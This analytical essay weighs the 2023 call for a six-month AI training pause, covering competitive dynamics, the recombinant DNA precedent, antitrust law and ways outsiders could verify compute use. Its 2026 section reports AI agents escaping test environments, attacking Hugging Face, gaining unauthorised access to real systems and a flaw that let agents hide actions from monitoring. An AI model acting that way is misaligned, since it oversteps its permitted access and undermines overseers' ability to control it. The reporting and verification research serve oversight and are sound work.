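A model trained during the six months would probably have appeared by early 2024. The table shows the models on the list, other than GPT-4, that developers announced by January 2024, with compute figures from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimated training compute | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | about equal |
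| Inflection-2 | Inflection | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | about half |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 times |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu (China) | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | a little over half |

Only Gemini 1.0 Ultra clearly used more training compute than GPT-4. Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, so at least part of the work fell within the proposed six-month pause. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 Turbo also used more. Its training data ran to April 2023, so OpenAI did some training after the letter, but the estimate of its compute is based on test scores and is only 5% above GPT-4's, a difference far smaller than the method's typical error. OpenAI may have built the model by continuing to train GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, came out by March 2024, and Epoch puts both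 below GPT-4.

An OpenAI spokesperson had already denied that the company was training GPT-5. At the MIT event in April, Altman repeated the denial and said the company would not start for some time.

Public evidence suggests that full compliance would have interrupted one training run, at Google, though Epoch's list covers only models that developers disclosed and would miss any run that a company abandoned. The request therefore looks modest, but it would have affected the companies unevenly. A halt at GPT-4's level would have affected OpenAI little, since it already had GPT-4 and, by its own account, was not training a successor, while Google would have had to stop work on the model it was counting on to catch up.

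The pool had grown by June 2025, when Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted over 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The detailed list has 33, from 12 developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Not all of them would have broken a rule set at exactly GPT-4's level. Fourteen have training compute estimates above GPT-4's, and eight have no numerical estimate.

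### When a laboratory would stop

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each decide whether to stop without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how A would rank the four possible outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), depending on what it wants most. B ranks them the same way from its own side.

| A's choice | B's choice | Rank if A most wants to lead | Rank if A most wants a joint halt |
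|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Stop | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | Race | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each most want to lead, and score the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although they would each have got 3 by stopping together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each laboratory does better by breaking its promise, so somebody has to lower the payoff from racing.

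If both laboratories most want a joint halt, A does best by copying B. It prefers to stop if B stops (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). In this situation, called an assurance game, a promise to stop can be enough to bring about a joint halt if the other side believes it.

How sure A has to be depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that B stops. Let G be how much better a joint halt is for A than racing while B stops, and let L be how much A loses by stopping alone when it could have raced too. Then A should stop if

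p > L / (G + L)

If developer A would lose as much from being left behind as it would gain from a joint halt, it needs to be more than 50% sure that developer B will stop too. If it would lose nine times as much, it needs to be more than 90% sure. Each additional rival makes that confidence harder to reach. If a single defector would ruin the halt, and each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With eleven rivals, the number each developer on Epoch's 2025 list would have had, it is about 31%.

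The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued for a voluntary pause on the assumption that laboratories would stop if their competitors did. It wrote that it believed the leading companies "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who cofounded FLI and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) the same when the six months ran out. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a race to the bottom. "So no company can pause alone," he said, adding that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

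An executive's private remarks to the letter's organiser are weak evidence of what that executive would do. Tim Hwang, chief executive of the regulatory-data company FiscalNote, thought the letter's concerns were valid but doubted that anyone could act on them. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, quotes him describing an arms race worth tens of billions of dollars and calling it impractical "to tell an entire industry to stop making money". He was describing companies that want above all to lead. Hwang also had a commercial interest, since FiscalNote was supplying data to ChatGPT.

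The companies' behaviour in 2023 can't settle who was right, because a laboratory that expects its rivals to race will race too, whether or not its leaders sincerely want to stop.

Several critics concentrated on the bottom row of the table, which is the same in both cases. Bill Gates, Microsoft's cofounder, said in early April 2023 that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and he wondered who could stop and whether every country would agree to. Mallows, in *A six month pause on new artificial intelligence won't stop the race*, warned that companies that complied could fall irreversibly behind while competitors ignored the letter or paid it lip service. He pointed out that nobody from OpenAI had signed, nor had anyone from the top management of Microsoft or Google DeepMind.

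A laboratory could also announce a unilateral halt but keep training and only delay its next release a little. Without a way to check, its rivals would have no reason to follow. If the laboratory did stop, it would give the lead to whichever competitor cared least about the danger.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what safeguards the company needs before training or releasing more capable models. It had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones, but many readers took the policy as a promise to pause alone under some conditions.

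### Would China have caught up?

China was the most common example of a rival that would carry on. Daniel Petre, a technology investor whom Meyer quotes, asked whether anyone really thought the Chinese would stop if OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google did. Villasenor pointed out that an American moratorium would have no force abroad. Mallows thought the plan would fail unless the United States and China acted together.

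The Future of Life Institute gave two answers to the objection that others would catch up during a pause. It said that nobody wins by developing an uncontrollable system, which will persuade only those who already accept FLI's view of the danger. It also said that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". FLI offered no evidence for this, but later data support it. The first Chinese model on Epoch's list, GLM-4, appeared ten months after GPT-4's release and used a little over half as much compute, by Epoch's estimates. GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro, the first Chinese models estimated to have used more compute than GPT-4, came later in 2024. A Chinese laboratory that kept working through the six months would have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

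Whether America would have kept its lead over China depends on how long the pause lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's advantage in compute at about ten to one. If China's compute grew fivefold a year, the pace Epoch found for the largest training runs, and America's stood still, the advantage would shrink to about 4.5 to one after six months and vanish after about 17. These figures are illustrative, since total compute and the largest training run need not grow at the same rate. A pause that lasted until laboratories could show their systems were safe might have erased the lead.

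Most advocates of a longer halt want it to include China. Astral Codex Ten quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and must keep it. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down together, his essay also called for slowing China's progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China Daily replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". A Chinese laboratory has little reason to join a halt whose sponsors say it is meant to keep China behind.

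### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave recombinant DNA research as its example of a voluntary pause that worked. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined from different sources, usually different organisms. FLI wrote that scientists halted experiments with it in the 1960s and 1970s because of safety hazards, until the Asilomar conference of 1975 produced rules for doing them safely.

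The actual moratorium was narrower. In July 1974, eleven researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The researchers also urged caution about inserting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask for limits on other work. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to let most of the research resume under precautions that increased with the risk, while ruling out the most dangerous experiments. The halt had lasted seven months, and no breach of it has come to light.

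Berg's group had several advantages. It included some of the technique's inventors, who were giving up their own experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public money. In Britain, the Medical Research Council asked its scientists to comply. Biologists had little to gain from working in secret, because credit came from publishing. The restriction was also easy to apply, since researchers know before they begin whether an experiment will put a toxin gene into a bacterium. The letter proposed an international meeting early the next year, so nobody was being asked to stop indefinitely.

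Like the biologists, the AI laboratories of 2023 were few in number, but the rest of the comparison mostly weakens FLI's case. The people in charge of the largest training runs had not signed FLI's letter, and they answered to investors who expected a return. They could also benefit from breaking a pause without publishing their methods, by selling access to a model and keeping secret how they had made it.

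Even biological research became harder to restrain once money and competition were involved. The US National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations binding conditions for its grants in 1976, the year investors founded the biotechnology company Genentech. In 1977 it emerged that a group at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with others to clone the insulin gene, had used a carrier molecule that the agency had not yet certified. By then a laboratory could lose its federal funding for breaking the rules, whereas FLI's pause had no equivalent penalty.

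### The company pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies halted some of their training in 2026, after their own models broke into other people's computers. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August.

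| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models |
| Length | Two weeks | "Several weeks", and longer for some environments | 11 days |
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model had critical cyber capabilities | The incidents during cybersecurity tests | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error |
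| Who announced it | OpenAI, on 18 August | Anthropic, on 31 August | OpenAI, by 25 September |

Both companies continued most of their other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had used the two weeks to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products had continued throughout. OpenAI's statement does not mention pre-training, the main target of FLI's demand.

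Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models. Anthropic's own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, of the higher-risk environments, meaning the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for reward. The company had resumed most reinforcement learning by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or install a better monitor.

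OpenAI's September pause was the broadest of the three. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped and reached the live internet by finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming.

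OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have kept its own pause going all that time.

Neither company named an outsider who had confirmed that the training stopped. Anthropic did plan an independent review of its incidents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On 22 October, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards,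 but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

These episodes show that Tegmark's remark was too strong. A company can pause alone for a few weeks, even at what OpenAI called "great cost", if its own models are attacking outsiders and continuing looks worse than losing time. But the incidents had changed the companies' incentives, and neither company made its pause conditional on a competitor's. The longest halt with a stated length lasted two weeks, compared with the 26 FLI called for. Each company also decided what to stop and when it was safe to resume.

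Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign. She argued that pacing AI development means laboratories taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and does not require a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view but said that, given market pressure, there was no assurance OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time.

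Anthropic similarly distinguished slowing down within a company, which it had done, from pacing across the field, which it said needed coordination between government and industry. It wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for field-wide pacing as soon as possible.

### Whether competitors may agree to stop

The word "lawful" was there because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious of competitors who agree to limit what they produce. In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised.

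The question reached a court three months later. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, since renamed) responded favourably the same day. On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want an injunction and treble damages.

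The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

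The plaintiffs don't object to a company that slows down by itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they say the law forbids only the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. Under that argument, a company can safely stop alone, but it has little incentive to do so. The joint commitment that FLI hoped would relieve competitive pressure is the kind of agreement the plaintiffs say is illegal. If the laboratories had made the pause public, as FLI asked, they would have supplied much of the evidence for such a lawsuit.

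A good motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger public safety. Laboratories that defended a pause by saying competition was making AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that a temporary halt to write shared safety standards is different from a permanent ban on price competition, and a court might agree. But in 2023 their lawyers would have had to warn them of a real risk of liability.

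FLI's fallback, a government moratorium, would have mostly avoided the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a binding order is not making an agreement with its rivals. Companies can generally lobby together for such an order without breaking antitrust law. The plaintiffs in the 2026 case stress that no agency compelled the slowdown and that Congress has enacted no exemption. A waiver looked unlikely because President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

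The courts have not yet decided whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down for the sake of safety. In October, SpaceXAI was trying to separate itself from the case and move its part to arbitration, Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let it separate, but that ruling concerns only which companies stay in the case.

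## How outsiders could detect a forbidden training run

John Villasenor wrote in a Brookings commentary that a laboratory's breaches of a moratorium would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, for which inspectors can track uranium and centrifuges because both are hard to obtain, hard to work with and useful for very little else. He called AI's main ingredients, data and computing power, readily accessible, and they have countless permitted uses.

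Computing power is easy to get in small amounts, but the pause applied to training runs that needed very large amounts. A run of GPT-4's size would have been a substantial industrial operation with a physical footprint that outsiders could estimate.

### The footprint of a GPT-4-scale run

In early 2023 the usual chip for such a run was Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. At 35% utilisation (35% of that peak), one chip performs

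3.12 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 9.4 × 10^18 operations per day

At that rate, the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch estimates for GPT-4 would take about 2.2 million chip-days. A laboratory could use 25,000 chips for 90 days, or 12,000 for the full six-month pause.

An A100 chip draws up to 400 watts, so 25,000 of them need up to 10 megawatts. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that to 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes use. The chips alone would have cost about $250 million, at around $10,000 each. The electricity company, the chip seller and the owner of the building would all have known that a large cluster existed.

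The same run takes less time or space on newer chips. Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. A present-day cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish a GPT-4-scale run in about seven days at 35% utilisation, or six at 40%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so a cluster of 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts.

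| Chips | Time for a GPT-4-scale run | Approximate power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 A100s | 90 days | 20 MW |
| 12,000 A100s | 184 days | 10 MW |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 days | 100 MW |
| 3,800 H100s | 184 days | 4 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. A site of that size is recognisable because it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A one-megawatt site can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. They base the 10-megawatt figure on one study, by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, though intelligence agencies may do better.

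If the figure is roughly right, a laboratory trying to match GPT-4's compute within the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have needed a site at least large enough to be barely detectable by satellite. With H100s, a laboratory could do this using less than half as much power. A limit fixed at GPT-4's compute has therefore become harder for outsiders to monitor, even though the largest data centres have become easier to see.

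Electricity records help too, since a data centre draws a large, steady load. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw such loads, and the US government has identified 137 such mines. An inspector with a utility's cooperation could shorten the list of suspect buildings but would still have to visit those left on it.

Neither method shows what the chips are computing. The pause did not cover existing products, so companies that complied would have kept their data centres running. Villasenor's objection is strongest here, because an outsider could have seen that a cluster was busy but not whether it was answering customers' questions or training GPT-5.

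### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Villasenor's contrast with nuclear materials is less convincing on supply. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-speed memory these chips use, and only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Anyone can rent a few chips, but the equipment for a frontier training run depends on fewer suppliers than Villasenor's description suggests.

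Nuclear technology also has permitted uses. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium. So the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to check how a plant uses its centrifuges as well as whether it has them.

Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but they can't tell by examining a chip whether it spent the last three months on a forbidden training run or running existing models for customers, unless something recorded its work. Intercepting the finished model is no easier, since it is a file that its owner can copy.

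Missiles were easier to monitor than training runs. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Both sides could check compliance without learning much about the factories' other work. The two countries never agreed on a computer chip both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it.

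War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI clusters are as conspicuous as silos, but like fermenters they can be used for many purposes.

### Shavit's scheme

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published a plan in March 2023, the same month as FLI's letter, to give AI chips the record of training they lacked. He wanted governments to be able to check that large training runs followed the rules without seeing developers' data or models, and without monitoring personal computers.

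His scheme starts with each chip's firmware, its built-in software. At random moments during training, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip and copy whatever part of the model's current weights (its parameters) the chip's memory held, for the developer to keep. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and store it for an inspector to find later. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but if the developer later presented different weights, their hash wouldn't match. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before the copy was made.

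A fingerprint means little by itself, so the developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the training data in the order used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved during training. An inspector who found a fingerprint on a chip would ask the developer which transcript accounts for it. To test the answer, the inspector would pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and see whether the result roughly matched the later checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, but repeating a few short stretches would take far less.

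To protect trade secrets, this check would take place on a small cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The developer would hand over hashes of the transcript beforehand, so that it couldn't alter the transcript later. The inspector would learn only whether the transcript was genuine and whether the run obeyed the rules.

All of this fails if a developer has chips that nobody knows about. Shavit therefore wanted governments to track every chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory of who held each one. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the stored fingerprints.

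They would not need to inspect all of them. Let f be the share of an owner's chips that took part in a forbidden run and n the number that the inspectors pick at random. Each pick misses with probability 1 − f, so the probability of finding at least one offending chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips took part in a training run and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one that took part is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If a quarter of the chips took part, 11 inspections are enough for the same result. The chance depends on the share of chips that took part and hardly at all on the total number. Shavit's figures imply that there were fewer than 2 million AI chips in the world in 2022. A run on 12,000 of them would have involved at least 0.6%, so about 500 inspections would have given a 95% chance of finding it, if the chips had kept records.

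Shavit's own formula also allows for the chance that an inspected chip took part but recorded nothing. If chips save r snapshots a day on average, the probability that a chip has at least one after t days is 1 − e^(−rt), and the formula multiplies f by this probability. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day run, the probability is about 95%. In the example with 300 inspections, the chance of detection falls slightly, to 94%.

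He estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding any run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. He assumed a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector per year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. If the 10 million chips were only as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 77,000 samples a year to catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP, but 2.4 million to catch runs the size of GPT-3's.

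The guarantee has two weaknesses that would have mattered to FLI. First, it applies only to runs that reach twice the permitted compute, because a fingerprint saved before the limit doesn't show that the developer kept training past it. Regulators could deal with this by using half the real limit in their calculations. The second weakness, timing, is harder to fix. A monthly inspection would come too late for a run that takes a week, and by then the developer could have copied the finished model anywhere. Shavit suggests a lower trigger and continuous sampling, which would require more inspectors.

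In spring 2023 only some of the scheme's components existed. Nvidia had used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, so manufacturers knew how to restrict a chip's behaviour. Some AI chips may have had suitable security features, but none was recording fingerprints for inspectors, and manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the features the scheme needed. Researchers had published methods for confirming a training transcript, but others had published ways to fool those methods. American export controls required some tracking of chip sales, but nobody kept a worldwide directory, and there was no trusted cluster or inspectorate. Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and expected to exempt some chips until somebody found a way to do so.

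He described his paper as a high-level design with a list of open problems. If governments had imposed a moratorium that April, they could not have used the design.

### What researchers have built since

By 2026 a small research field had formed around these problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted that May. Over 100 participants discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

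Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task in two. An inspector has to confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, and also that there is no undeclared work, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one. They propose six layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
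- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. But they expect that developers could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done.

The main methods differ in how much they reveal, to the inspector and to everyone else.

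| Method | What it detects | Readiness | Cost to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | In use | Low |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Usable if utilities cooperate | Low, though they show how busy a site is |
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Usable now, with access | Moderate |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs more secure chips | Low |
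| Network devices and power sensors, with re-running of samples | Work that differs from what the developer declared | Prototypes | Low if the equipment is secure, otherwise high |
| Records kept by the chip | The chip's work in the most detail | Needs years of research | Low if the equipment is secure, otherwise high |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Usable now | Moderate |
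| Inspectors inside laboratories | Most breaches at known sites | Usable now, with access | Very high |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways to keep track of chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leaves. Or each chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Existing chips don't protect their keys well enough against a determined government.

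Outsiders who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of all its work and shows that too little chip time was left over for a forbidden run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 18.4 million chip-days available in six months, and a GPT-4-scale run at 35% utilisation would take about 700,000, or 3.8%. The operator would therefore have to account convincingly for more than 96% of the cluster's time, and for even more if it might run its chips more efficiently. A run of this size would be harder to hide in a smaller data centre, since the operator of a 10,000-chip cluster would have to account for only 62% of its time to rule one out.

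Scher and Thiergart also suggest that regulators could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but limit the data flowing in and out of each group. This would have suited FLI's pause unusually well, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips answering customers' questions need to exchange much less. A company could still serve its existing models, as FLI wanted, but could not efficiently combine the groups to train a new one. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code, though inspectors would have to visit the site and monitor it.

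Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes a pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that intercepts network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the work to see whether it matches what the operator declared. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. This is a better test than a demonstration by the seller, but both accounts come from the firms themselves, and a rack holds only a few dozen chips. *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (Free Times, 2026) notes that neither firm's method would catch training in a hidden data centre.

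*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, proposes equipment that rival governments could add quickly to existing data centres. Its design relies on controlling the flow of information, so the two sides would not have to agree on a trusted chip, something the Americans and Russians never managed to do.

Estimates of how long it would take to develop verification vary widely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), judges that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found even less agreement about checks built into hardware. Some experts thought these could reach production at scale in two years with tens of millions of dollars, while others thought them impossible.

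These forecasts concern a harder problem than FLI's. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers can split training across many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the inspected parties include armies and intelligence agencies with secrets to protect. An American regulator checking a few American companies in 2023 would have faced none of these difficulties in full. A company usually can't direct an intelligence agency to attack the inspector's equipment, and it risks prosecution if it obstructs a lawful inspection. A domestic check could therefore be fairly effective even if compliance is "not verifiable today" in the Oxford sense.

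### The cost of looking inside

Better detection usually requires the inspected side to reveal more. War on the Rocks describes an early case from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven, though neither number came from a scientific calculation. Inspections offered reassurance but also opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

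An AI company has reason to be cautious about sharing records of its chip use. A rival could use them to learn when the company runs experiments, how many chips it has to spare and how often they fail. By combining even a narrow report with hiring and electricity data, the rival might work out when the company's next model was due.

Cryptography could let an inspector confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without learning anything else about it. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without revealing the data. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, recent chips can do some of this, but some governments could probably defeat their security.

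AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that nobody needs to wait for such technology. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside both countries' laboratories. They could read, but not alter, the companies' internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, and question employees. AI companies already log their experiments to keep track of their chips, so most of the evidence exists. A large unauthorised run would be very hard to hide from someone reading those logs.

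The weak point of inspections is persuading anyone to accept them, because inspectors could leak the laboratories' secrets. AI Frontiers argues that foreign governments can steal those secrets anyway, by hacking or recruiting insiders. Even if so, a company that suspects that some of its secrets are leaking still has reason to protect the rest. The objection is less serious for a purely American pause, because the inspectors could be American officials bound by confidentiality rules. Amodei moved some way towards accepting inspections in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, as The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports.

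### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers could be one of the strongest means of detection, because a large training run involves many people, including researchers, engineers and data-centre staff. Villasenor, however, treated them as an exception to his claim that nobody would detect a breach.

The sampling formula also gives an estimate of the chance that someone reports a forbidden run. If 200 people know about the run (OpenAI credited more than that for GPT-4) and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 50 people, it is about 39%. These estimates are rough because colleagues influence one another and a company could choose loyal staff for a secret project. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and whom they are loyal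 to.

Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, and ready to use. A programme would need a confidential channel to the inspectors and protection against dismissal and lawsuits. In 2023 it would also have had to overcome a culture of secrecy. Baker and colleagues cite later reporting that AI companies had suppressed whistleblowers. A government could have set up a channel faster than it could have redesigned a chip, and inspectors would have learned from even one tip which of thousands of buildings to visit.

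A public pause would have made whistleblowing easier in one respect, by giving employees a violation to report. If a company had publicly promised to stop, an employee who knew about a large training run would have had evidence that the company had broken its promise.

### What outsiders would still miss

Undeclared sites are the most obvious gap. Epoch AI has used public records to locate the facilities that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips to their owners. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to known smaller companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million may be unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner works to conceal it, though they think one near 100,000 would be hard to hide.

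Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips through the supply chain than into searching for secret buildings. They also worry about training spread across several sites, each too small to attract attention. As such training becomes more efficient, inspectors will have to monitor smaller data centres. The possibility of it is already an argument against exempting small clusters from the rules.

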